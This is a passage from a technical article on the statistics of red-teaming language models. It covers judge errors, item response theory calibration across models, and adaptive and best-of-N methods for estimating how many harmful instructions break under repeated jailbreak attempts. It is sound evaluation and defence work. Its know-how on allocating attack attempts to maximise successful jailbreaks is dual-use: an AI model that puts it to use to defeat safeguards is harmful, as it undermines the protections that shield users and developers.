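*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several recorded successes on each instruction instead of stopping at the first. With a true success rate of 0.02 and the example judge, five recorded successes include at least one real one 91% of the time. All five would be false on an unbreakable instruction, so someone still has to read the responses. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. When all the other judges got a response wrong, the remaining judge was right at most 30% of the time.

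Judges also miss real successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model judge that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known problems. It concludes that a recorded rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate. If a red team's judge had an independent 80% chance of missing each success, an instruction whose ten trials all succeeded would still have an 11% chance of being recorded as having no successes.

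The judge errors that most distort a difficulty ranking are those that vary between instructions, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found such errors. Suppose two instructions both have a true success rate of 0.02, and the judge recognises 90% of successes on each, but wrongly passes 1% of failures on one and 10% on the other. The recorded rates are 0.028 and 0.116, so the second instruction looks about four times as easy. Further trials would only make the team more confident in this false difference. In that study, keeping only the 41 instructions that judges handled best raised the judges' average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. But this also changes the test set, and may remove important harms that are hard to judge.

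### Why the apparent best are overestimates

Choosing instructions by their estimated difficulty introduces another error, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose a red team again has 100 instructions that all have a success rate of 0.1. It makes ten trials on each and picks the ten instructions with the most successes as a quick test of the developer's planned fix. In the original trials, attempts on those ten succeeded about 28% of the time. The developer then applies a fix that does nothing. When the team retests the ten instructions, about 10% of attempts succeed, so the fix appears to have removed nearly two-thirds of the risk.

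Psychometricians call this *capitalisation on chance*. Instructions rank at the top partly because they are easy to break and partly because more attempts happened to succeed than would on average, so their success rates tend to fall in further trials.

#### The problem in adaptive exams

Adaptive exams have the same problem with discrimination, because selecting items for maximum information favours those whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration. Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, illustrate this with 100 simulated items that are identical except for their estimation errors. Selecting the ten that appear most informative overstates the test's information by 20%.

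Willem van der Linden and Cornelis Glas studied the effect on adaptive tests in 2000. They found that the tests used items more often when the items had been calibrated on smaller samples, especially samples of 250, as Olea, Barrada and colleagues recount in *Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem* (2012). The least certain estimates have the largest errors, and the selection rule picks items whose errors happen to be favourable. A larger pool made this worse because it contained more errors to choose from.

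Olea and colleagues simulated tests drawn from pools of 197 and 788 items. With the larger pool and 500 people in the calibration sample, more than 90% of the items selected for people of middling ability had overestimated discriminations. The estimates of test information were about 30% too high, and close to 40% too high in the worst cases. With 1,000 people, they were between 12% and 24% too high. Tests with randomly chosen items had almost no such problem.

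An adaptive test with a target standard error would therefore stop too early. Veldkamp (2012), in *Ensuring the future of computerized adaptive testing*, considered this a serious threat to adaptive testing because shorter tests are one of its main advantages.

The ability estimates are affected much less. For people of middling ability, Olea and colleagues found no difference in actual accuracy between the two calibration samples, even though the reported precision was wrong. In *CAT with a Poorly Calibrated Item Bank*, Yao and Linacre (1991) had language experts guess the difficulties of 69 Chinese test items. The guesses were off by 1.0 on average, a large error on the scale used, but the ability estimates of 30 examinees did not differ significantly from those based on difficulties estimated from the responses. A sample of 30 could miss modest effects, but the result makes sense because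 errors in many items' difficulties partly cancel out when a test combines them into one ability estimate.

A red team that measures the target model's ability would benefit from the same cancellation, but one that ranks individual instructions would not, because each instruction's difficulty is itself a result it reports.

#### Remedies

The cleanest remedy is to use different data for choosing and for estimating. In *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, van der Linden and Glas treat adaptive testing as picking the best subset from many noisy candidates, and propose cross-validation for it. Olea and colleagues describe another version, which calibrates every item twice and uses one set of estimates to select items and the other to score the test. The red team in the example could make ten fresh trials on each of its ten chosen instructions before the developer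 applies the fix. This would take 100 attempts and give an unbiased estimate of their average success rate, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

Shrinkage needs no extra attempts. If the beta-binomial model and its prior are right, the shrunken estimates are correct on average for any group of instructions that the team selects by their results. When all the instructions are equally hard, their counts vary only by chance, so the fitted prior is very narrow and pulls every estimate close to 10%, and the apparent best no longer stand out. However, this protection depends on the quality of the prior, which a team can't estimate well from few instructions.

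Exam researchers have also tried selecting items more cautiously. Olea and colleagues matched items to the test-taker on difficulty alone, which nearly eliminated the bias but made the ability estimates less accurate. Choosing items almost at random early in the test and by information later reduced the bias somewhat without making the estimates less accurate. Veldkamp and Verschoor subtracted a margin for uncertainty from each item's information, subtracting most from the items that seemed most informative. The benefit was smaller than they expected. In a 20-item test, the typical error in ability was 0.80 with ordinary selection and 0.82 or 0.83 with the cautious methods. Cautious selection makes the reported precision more realistic, but it doesn't necessarily improve the test.

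A margin for uncertainty could be counterproductive for a red team because it would penalise the instructions with the fewest trials, where another attempt is most informative. It would also do nothing about underestimated success rates, which are harder to discover than overestimated ones. A team keeps attempting an instruction that looks easier than it is, and the failures soon lower the estimate, but it may never return to one that looks harder than it is. In the example with 100 equal instructions, 35 show no successes in the first ten trials, and a team that worked only from the top of its list would ignore all of them.

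Fresh trials don't remove the judge's errors. If the judge often mistakes failed attempts for successes on an instruction, that instruction will rank high in the first batch, and it will score high again in the second if the same judge is used. A person should therefore read the responses recorded as successes for the top-ranked instructions.

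## Difficulty estimates taken from other models

A red team can also estimate difficulty without using attempts on the target model, by calibrating its instructions on models that somebody has already tested. This could help most with the hard instructions, about which a few trials reveal so little. Suppose that records from other models predict an instruction's attack difficulty with a standard error of $\tau$. The team would need

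$$n=\frac{1}{\tau^2\,p(1-p)}$$

trials of its own to be equally precise. If $\tau=1$, the prediction is worth 11 trials when $p=0.1$ and 101 trials when $p=0.01$. Even a crude prediction with $\tau=2$ is worth 25 trials when $p=0.01$, more than the average of twenty per instruction that the team in the earlier example could afford.

Two studies from 2026 calibrated safety benchmarks on large groups of language models, scoring one response from each model to each fixed prompt. Neither measured repeated attempts by an attack method, so their item difficulties reflect which prompts models tend to refuse, not how often an attack on an instruction succeeds.

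### Six benchmarks and up to 82 models

Spagliardi and colleagues took recorded responses to four benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and ran two multiple-choice benchmarks themselves on 29 models. For each random split, they set ten models aside, calibrated the two-parameter model on the rest, and gave each of the ten an adaptive test. They then ranked the ten by estimated ability and by share of safe responses on the full benchmark, and averaged the correlation between the two rankings over 70 to 100 splits.

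The table shows this agreement at the shortest length where adaptive selection reached 0.90, and the agreement from the same number of randomly chosen items. Adaptive selection never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, where the search stopped at about 3,000 items.

| Benchmark | Models | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
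| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection did clearly better than random selection on three benchmarks and slightly better on WMDP. The two did equally well on HarmBench, and random selection did much better on SafetyBench.

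Most of the saving on AIR-Bench comes from using a small sample at all. The beta-binomial model from the previous section gives a rough check, with language models in place of instructions and prompts in place of trials. The score on $n$ random prompts should correlate with the full score at about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+s}},$$

where $s$ (the earlier $\alpha+\beta$) is small when the models' safety scores differ widely. An agreement of 0.73 from six prompts implies $s\approx5$, which predicts 0.94 from 38 prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues found 0.93. By this formula, about 22 random prompts would reach 0.90 on AIR-Bench. That is already a saving of 99.6%, compared with 99.9% for the six adaptive ones.

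The formula may also explain why random choice does so well on HarmBench. There $s$ is only about 3, which means the models differ greatly in how safely they respond, so almost any handful of prompts will rank them nearly correctly. Spagliardi and colleagues attribute the result to low variance between models, but the low $s$ suggests high variance. On SafetyBench, where $s$ is about 70, the models are much more alike, so a random sample has to be large.

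SafetyBench is the more worrying case for adaptive testing. With 19 items, adaptive selection reached 0.71 and random selection 0.46, but random selection later overtook it and reached 0.90 with about 556 items. Scoring the random items by estimated ability worked as well as scoring them by the share of safe responses, so the problem seems to be how the items were selected. With ten of the 29 models set aside, only 19 remained to calibrate 11,435 items. Many of the items that looked most discriminating probably did so by chance, and they may have been a poor sample of the whole benchmark. This can't be the full explanation, because adaptive selection did slightly better than random on WMDP with the same number of models.

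Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive selection to gain most on benchmarks whose items vary most in discrimination. They were only partly right. SimpleSafetyTests had the least variation of the six benchmarks and still gained, while SafetyBench had nearly the most variation.

They also tried choosing one fixed list of items for all models. At each step, their best general method added the item that most reduced the total standard error across the calibration models. With the item counts in the table, it reached 0.88 on AIR-Bench, 0.90 on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, 0.87 on Anthropic Red Team and 0.85 on WMDP. This is only slightly worse than adaptive selection, and a team can run a fixed list all at once.

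### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used more models and a different measure of success. They collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, with randomness set to its minimum. Five consist of harmful requests, one of harmless requests that look harmful, one of health questions and one of questions that test truthfulness. They dropped items that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067.

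In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated the items on three-quarters of the models and tested the rest. They judged a short test by how closely it predicted a model's score on the full benchmark. For a fair comparison, they put random sets of items through the same prediction step.

With ten items, adaptive selection had 18% to 34% lower error than random selection on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (the harmless requests that look harmful). With 25 items, its error was 4% to 21% lower. By 50 items, random selection predicted scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

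Adaptive selection helped on HarmBench in one study but not in the other. Some of the contrast comes from their different measures. If a short test has correlation $\rho$ with the full score, its prediction error is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Raising $\rho$ from 0.90 to 0.94 cuts the error by about 20%, so a modest change in rank agreement can appear as a large drop in error. Rank agreement among ten models is also a coarse measure, since swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it by 0.012. The difference between 0.90 and 0.92 on HarmBench is less than two such swaps.

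But the measures can't account for everything. In the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, nine random HarmBench prompts gave an agreement of 0.88. Cutting the corresponding error by 18% to 34% would raise the agreement to between 0.92 and 0.95. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report values within that range, 0.92 to 0.94, for ten adaptive items on the three benchmarks. Random selection therefore probably worked about equally well in both studies, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had the better adaptive test, which did better with ten items than the other study did with 17.

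The number of models is one likely reason. Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated HarmBench on 67 models at a time, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 144. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports simulations in which errors in item parameters fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, so going from 67 to 144 would make them about a third smaller. The two studies also used different models, different versions of the benchmark and different software to fit the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also predicted scores from the share of items passed as well as from estimated ability. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

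### How far to trust the item parameters

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how stable their calibration was. They split the models into two random halves, fitted the items separately on each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, without priors, these items kept on average 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

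The cause is an extreme form of the capitalisation on chance that affects adaptive exams. Suppose that the 60 safest of 96 models all refuse a request and the other 36 all comply. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Among hundreds of items, a few are likely to divide a small sample this neatly by luck, and those items rank at the top of the list.

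With priors on the item parameters, the 25 best items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, and the estimates for most other items hardly changed. This is a big improvement, but the remaining error still matters. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so the peak information from items that keep 68% of their discrimination is less than half of what the calibration predicted. The true standard error would be about 1.5 times the reported one. Calibrating on all the models instead of half of them should give more stable estimates, but would not remove the error.

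Rasch's model avoids unstable discriminations by making them all equal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks with a likelihood-ratio test. Rasch's model nevertheless scored better on seven of the eight under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter heavily. They dismiss this as an effect of the heavy penalty, and point out that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. Both results can be right. The items do differ in discrimination, but about 170 models may be too few to establish by how much. A red team that only wants to rank instructions by difficulty might reasonably prefer the simpler model.

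#### Simulations of small calibration samples

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon et al., 2026) studied the same problem by simulation, where the true parameters are known. AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers than human exams, and the usual software assumes that abilities are normally distributed, whereas models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. Jiang and colleagues derived realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks and simulated responses under 18,000 conditions.

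They compared four ways to fit the items. Marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters, are the established methods. Variational inference, which Spagliardi and colleagues used, is a faster approximation. The fourth method trains two neural networks, one for the models and one for the items. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, had used it with only 12 models.

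The established methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. This is a problem for safety benchmarks, where many models may have near-perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time.

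*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates. This may be because the models were chosen to span all levels of capability and each entry in the response matrix was a success rate instead of a single pass or failure. The finding also concerns difficulty, which is easier to estimate than discrimination. If one model passes an item 20% of the time and a safer one passes it 80% of the time, the item's difficulty must lie between their abilities, even if its discrimination is uncertain.

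Repeated runs can't replace additional models, however. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same model again reduces the noise in its responses but doesn't create a new test-taker. If a model has an unusual weakness on some instruction, a thousand attempts will measure that weakness very precisely but won't show whether other models share it.

### One safety trait or several

Calibration on other models assumes that safety is a single trait. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately and looked for a smaller number of underlying factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

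They settled on three factors. *Refusal strictness* covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which tests whether refusals survive changes of style. OR-Bench-Hard belongs to the same factor but with the opposite sign, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other and around −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA and, less obviously, Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. This factor was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench and a set of health questions, and had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

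The case against a single trait is strong, but the exact number of traits is less certain. Two factors were best by one statistical criterion for the benchmark abilities, and by another when all the items were fitted together. The third factor may also reflect the scoring method more than safety. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and the health questions are scored by text matching, so models that phrase their refusals in ways the matcher misses would score badly on both.

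Harmful requests appear under all three factors, so a red team that calibrated its instructions on HarmBench-style refusals could not assume that the same ability predicts how a target model responds to AdvBench or Do-Not-Answer. It would do better to estimate a separate ability for each kind of instruction, or at least check that models rank similarly on all of them.

Mixing traits can reduce accuracy more than choosing items badly. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard without reversing the scores on the last, the models' ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with their ranking on the average. Reversing those scores raised the correlation to 0.96. On the average of all eight benchmarks, this correction improved the accuracy of random selection more than any of their selection methods did.

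### Whether difficulty carries over to a new model

Exam boards have long had to check whether a question is equally difficult for different groups. *Differential item functioning* occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of passing an item because they belong to different groups. A mathematics question about the rules of cricket may be harder for candidates who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at mathematics. A difference in pass rates alone isn't evidence of this, since one group may be more able, so the comparison has to match people on ability.

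The effect is *uniform* if only $b$ differs between the groups, which makes the item harder for one group by the same amount at every ability. It is *nonuniform* if the discrimination also differs, and the item may then favour one group at low ability and the other at high ability.

The *Mantel-Haenszel method* is a common test. It sorts test-takers into bands by total score. In band $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of passes and failures in the first group, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers in the second, and $T_k$ the total. The method combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

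$$\frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/T_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/T_k}.$$

Suppose a team has records of 80 models, with 20 from each of two developers in a less safe band and 20 from each in a safer band. In the less safe band, 12 of the first developer's models and six of the second's refuse a certain instruction. In the safer band, 18 and 14 do. The combined odds ratio is 3.6 and its logarithm is 1.3, so under Rasch's model the instruction is 1.3 units more difficult for the second developer's models than for equally safe models from the first. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.3, so even 80 models give only a rough estimate of the difference.

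#### Evidence from model families and reward models

Language models seem to behave like distinct groups. Takayama and Shimizu fitted an item response model to the records of 6,544 language models on a standard set of exam questions. In one subject, the model families did well on different questions, so models with the same average result had visibly different estimated abilities depending on their family. Those derived from Mistral's models formed a separate band.

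Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a similar pattern among 114 models. Six of these were reward models, which developers train to score other models' responses. The reward models did better than their overall ability predicted on tests of which response people prefer, and worse on mathematics. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 units.

A shift of 0.5 would change a success rate of 10% to 6% or 15%, which would not ruin a rough ranking of instructions. But these figures are averages over groups of questions, and the shift for a single instruction could be much larger. Neither study looked for such shifts in jailbreak attempts.

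Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters depend on the group of models they were fitted on and are not fixed properties of the items. If a developer trains a new model to refuse one kind of request, those requests will become harder to jailbreak while others stay the same, so the old difficulty ranking will be wrong for them. The groups of models also go out of date quickly. The 192 models include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but nothing from the GPT-6 series, so a red team testing GPT-6 Astra would be extrapolating.

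Earlier models also give no useful difficulty estimate for instructions that they all refuse. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 of their items (8%) because every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety questions. Instructions that every earlier model refuses may include many of those that a red team most needs to rank when it faces a well-defended model.

Scoring errors can also distort a calibration. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, the most able models will fail it most often, and the two-parameter model can only fit this as high difficulty or low discrimination. Land and Bikel used this pattern to find mistakes. They fitted each item twice, once assuming that a very able model would always match the recorded answer and once assuming that it never would, and flagged the items that the second version fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious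 items, 95% had a wrong recorded answer. A red team could look for instructions that safer models "fail" more often than less safe ones, since these may be harmless requests or requests that the judge scores wrongly.

#### A new attack method

Changing the attack method raises the same issue as changing the model. Suppose attempts with an old method succeed 10% of the time on one instruction and 2% of the time on another. If a new method lowers both attack difficulties by 2 units, the rates become 45% and 13%, and the ranking stays the same. If it lowers the first instruction's difficulty by 0.5 units and the second's by 3, the rates become 15% and 29%, and the ranking reverses. In testing terms, the second case is differential item functioning between attack methods.

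The benchmark studies offer little evidence here because they used fixed prompts. The closest evidence is that AHB, which varies the style of requests, belongs to the same factor as HarmBench. This suggests that models that refuse plain requests also tend to refuse restyled ones. The result concerns how the models rank, so the order of the instructions by difficulty could still change.

A red team can find out whether an instruction is unusually hard for its own target model by attempting it repeatedly. If the calibration predicts a success rate of 0.3, ten attempts would all fail only 3% of the time. The team can therefore test the borrowed ranking before relying on it by making a few attempts on instructions it expects to be easy. The same check would take far too many attempts for an instruction with a predicted rate of 0.01.

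### Predicting how susceptible a new model is

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied adversarial prompts, which is closer to a red team's situation. They gave 79 models the same 2,622 prompts, about a tenth of which were harmless, and tried to predict the attacker's overall success rate against each model from its responses to a few of the prompts. In each of 200 random splits, they had full records for 50 models and predicted the rates for the other 29.

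The simplest way to predict a new model's success rate is to use its success rate on the few prompts tried. Another way is to use Rasch's model, with item difficulties estimated from the 50 known models. Helm, Liu and Yang's own method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how much each pair of models differs on the same prompts, and places the models on a map where similar ones are close together. It then predicts a new model's success rate from its position on the map.

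With five prompts, Rasch's model was off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining it with the map and the simple success rate reduced the average error to 10.8 points. The map alone did worse than Rasch's model with ten or more prompts. So item difficulties from other models were useful, and the text of the responses added information that the pass/fail results lacked.

As with the adaptive tests, the benefit shrank quickly as the number of prompts grew. Combining the map with the simple success rate reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points at five prompts, 2.4 at ten and 0.3 at fifty. A team that can run fifty prompts hardly needs records from other models to estimate the overall rate.

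Helm and colleagues chose their prompts at random, so choosing them adaptively might work better. Harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as the typical category of harmful ones, which Helm and colleagues take as a sign of a general tendency that affects all kinds of request. This is consistent with the finding of several safety traits, because even in that analysis a single factor explained nearly half the variance.

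The study also shows how much a success rate depends on the judge and the system prompt. On the same responses, a judge that counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success recorded an average success rate of 51%, while a language model acting as judge recorded 23%. The difference is 1.3 in log-odds, as large as the gap between the two developers in the earlier example. The judges still ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. In a separate experiment on one small model, the success rate ranged from 22% to 80% when only the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) changed. Records from the same model may therefore be of little use if it was set up differently.

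These results concern a model's overall susceptibility, but a red team dividing its attempts among instructions needs to know how those instructions rank by difficulty. Errors in individual difficulty estimates tend to cancel out in an overall rate, as they do in an ability estimate, so an accurate overall prediction is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

### From fixed prompts to repeated attempts

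A single response to a fixed prompt gives little information about difficulty at the hard end of the scale. Suppose that, on each of 192 models, attempts succeed 10% of the time for one instruction and 0.1% of the time for another. With ordinary randomness, collecting one response per model would produce about 19 successes on the first instruction and probably none on the second. With randomness at its minimum, as in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, each model may give its most likely response. Every model could then refuse both instructions, and the two would look equally hard, even though a red team with twenty attempts would have an 88% chance of breaking the first and a 2% chance of breaking the second.

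Better records would contain success rates from repeated attempts on several earlier models, made with the attack method and judge that the team plans to use. Takayama and Shimizu simulated the benefit of such graded data, starting with 100 models that had binary results, each based on five runs per item. Adding 50 models with more precise probabilities of a correct answer improved the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with binary results. A developer that tests every new model with the same set of instructions will build up such records, but an outside team with a new method will have none.

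A team might predict a new instruction's difficulty from its wording. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a model that predicts a benchmark question's difficulty from its content, without needing responses to it. Such predictions could give each instruction its own prior, but whether they would work for attack difficulty is an open question.

Borrowed estimates can be worth using even if they aren't very accurate. Suppose a team has 100 instructions and 100 attempts. Half the instructions have a success rate of 0.2 and half have 0.02, but the team doesn't know which are which. If it tries each instruction once, it breaks 11 on average. Now suppose records from other models label 50 instructions as easy and 50 as hard, and the team rotates through those labelled easy until its attempts run out.

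| Share of labels that are right | Instructions broken on average |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16 |
| 50% | 10.5 |
| 20% | 5 |

Labels that are right 80% of the time raise the total by nearly half, and worthless labels lower it very little. Mostly wrong labels halve it, and the team might have such labels if, for example, the developer has since trained the model against the old weaknesses. The team should be able to notice this early, because the first 50 attempts would break about three instructions instead of the eight or so expected if the labels were as good as it believed.

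## Experiments that let the estimates direct the budget

A red team with no records from other models can still update its estimates after every attempt and use them to choose the next one, as an adaptive exam does. Researchers have tested this mainly for counting the instructions that a target model refuses reliably enough, and for predicting from a few attempts how many instructions would break under many more. A red team that wants to break as many instructions as possible has a different goal, so a rule that works well for those two purposes may work badly for it.

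### Counting the instructions above a threshold

In work first posted in November 2025 and later extended to AI agents, Kher and colleagues give each prompt its own Beta prior on its pass rate. For a harmful prompt, the pass rate is the refusal rate, or one minus the jailbreak success rate. After $r$ refusals in $n$ attempts, a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ prior becomes a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+r, \beta+n-r)$ posterior. Results on one prompt do not affect the estimate for another.

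The goal is to count the prompts whose pass rate exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. Unlike an average, this count helps show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated on a few prompts.

Let $q_i$ be the probability, given the results so far, that prompt $i$ is above the threshold. The expected count is the sum of the $q_i$, and its variance is

$$\sum_i q_i(1-q_i).$$

A prompt adds most to the variance when $q_i$ is near one half, and almost nothing once its results have settled the matter. Before each attempt, the algorithm works out what $q_i$ would become after a refusal ($q_i^+$) and after a non-refusal ($q_i^-$). If the refusal rate is $\theta_i$, one more attempt on prompt $i$ should reduce the variance by

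$$q_i(1-q_i)-\bigl[\theta_i\,q_i^+(1-q_i^+)+(1-\theta_i)\,q_i^-(1-q_i^-)\bigr].$$

The algorithm attempts the prompt with the largest expected reduction, updates that prompt's distribution and repeats. Since $\theta_i$ is unknown, the algorithm substitutes a value from the prompt's current Beta distribution. The *greedy* rule uses the mean. *Thompson sampling* uses a random draw, so it sometimes picks a prompt that the greedy rule would pass over.

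Suppose a team starts from a uniform prior and has made ten attempts on each of three instructions. The table shows the expected reduction in variance from an eleventh attempt on each.

| Refusals in ten attempts | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0032 | 0.0089 |
| 8 | 0.0105 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the greedy rule selects the instruction with eight refusals, because its refusal rate could easily be above or below 0.8. With a threshold of 0.95, that instruction's two non-refusals make it very unlikely that its rate is above the threshold, so the rule selects the instruction with ten refusals, whose rate still has only a 43% chance of being above 0.95.

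### What adaptive allocation saved

Kher and colleagues compared both rules with rotation on four benchmarks. To repeat each experiment up to 1,000 times, they collected a pool of responses to every prompt and replayed them in random order.

Two of the benchmarks tested AI agents. On GAIA, an agent answered 27 questions by searching the web, and on ALFWorld, another carried out 15 household tasks in a text simulation. On both benchmarks, the greedy rule needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than rotation. On GAIA, it reduced the average error in the count to half a question after eight runs per question, while rotation took 14. On MT-Bench, where a judge compared two models' answers to 80 prompts, the greedy rule needed less than half as many runs as rotation. Thompson sampling did slightly worse than the greedy rule, probably because the greedy rule already favours uncertain prompts and gains little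 from extra randomness.

The agent results are less impressive than they sound, because the savings measure how quickly each method approaches the estimate that all the stored responses would give. After ten runs per question, rotation's error by this standard was 3.4 times the greedy rule's on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When Kher and colleagues measured error against a plain count of the questions whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02, though they point out that this count is itself noisy with only 20 stored runs per question. So the greedy rule clearly reaches the result of a longer test sooner, but the agent experiments are weak evidence that it gets closer to the true value. On MT-Bench, which had more stored responses, the ratio was about 1.4 by either standard.

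#### The result on harmful prompts

The fourth benchmark, JailbreakBench, is the most relevant to a red team. Kher and colleagues sent its 100 harmful prompts to GPT-4o-mini in one fixed wording, so the results describe plain requests to a single model, not an attack method that varies its attempts. The table shows how much of the budget the greedy rule saved while matching the error that rotation reached after 50 attempts per prompt.

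| Refusal threshold | Saving |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.9 | Never settled at rotation's final error |
| 0.95 | 0% |

The savings vanish at high thresholds because confirming a very high refusal rate takes many attempts. With a uniform prior, a team needs 13 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that an instruction's refusal rate is above 0.8, but 58 to be as sure that it is above 0.95. In the stored responses, GPT-4o-mini refused 95 of the 100 prompts more than 95% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, short runs of refusals were enough to classify most of these prompts, and the greedy rule could spend its remaining attempts on the few doubtful ones. With a threshold of 0.95, nearly all of them stayed undecided for many attempts and looked alike, so the rule had little basis for choosing among them.

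Simulations by Kher and colleagues support this explanation. When all 100 simulated prompts had the same pass rate, the three methods performed alike. When half had a pass rate of 0.75 and the others almost always passed, the adaptive rules found the right count much faster than rotation.

The large savings at low thresholds are of limited use against a persistent attacker. An instruction with a refusal rate of 0.85 is above a threshold of 0.8, yet at least one of twenty attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Even at a refusal rate of 0.95, the figure is 64%. A developer worried about repeated attempts therefore needs a high threshold, and on this benchmark the greedy rule had no advantage at high thresholds.

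The threshold rule also works poorly for a team that wants to break instructions. With a threshold of 0.95, the greedy rule had tried only 26 of the 100 instructions after 100 attempts, and took up to 400 attempts to reach them all. Rotation tries every instruction in the first 100 attempts, and without prior information, an untried instruction is more likely to break than one that has already resisted several attempts. With a lower threshold, the greedy rule instead keeps returning to instructions with middling refusal rates, most of which have already broken.

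Adaptive allocation may be more useful for comparing two versions of a target model, such as before and after a fix. If the greedy rule runs separately on each version, the two get different numbers of attempts on each instruction, and part of any difference in the results may come from the allocation. Kher and colleagues avoid this by adding the two versions' expected reductions and attempting the chosen prompt on both. In simulations with 50 prompts and 25 attempts per version, this joint rule identified the better version 84% of the time, compared with about 74% for rotation. Separate greedy runs did better, at 92%, but gave the two versions matching attempts in only 6% of runs.

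### Predicting the effect of 1,000 attempts

An attacker may be able to make far more attempts than a red team. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, posted in early 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues use 100 attempts per instruction to predict how many instructions would break within 1,000 attempts each. They first estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the beta-binomial model from the success counts, as described earlier.

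The extrapolation follows from the fitted distribution. An instruction with success rate $p$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaged over the Beta distribution, the share of instructions still unbroken is

$$\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the approximation holds for large $N$. The parameter $\alpha$ therefore controls how fast the unbroken share falls. A small $\alpha$ means that many success rates lie close to zero, so further attempts break few of the remaining instructions.

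The version that usually worked best starts from the share that the team has already observed. If a share $U_n$ is unbroken after $n$ attempts each, the predicted share after $N$ is

$$U_N=U_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For the fairly well-defended model in the earlier example, with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, on average 26% of instructions are unbroken after 100 attempts each. Ten times as many attempts multiply that share by $10^{-0.4}$, or 0.40, which leaves about 11% unbroken.

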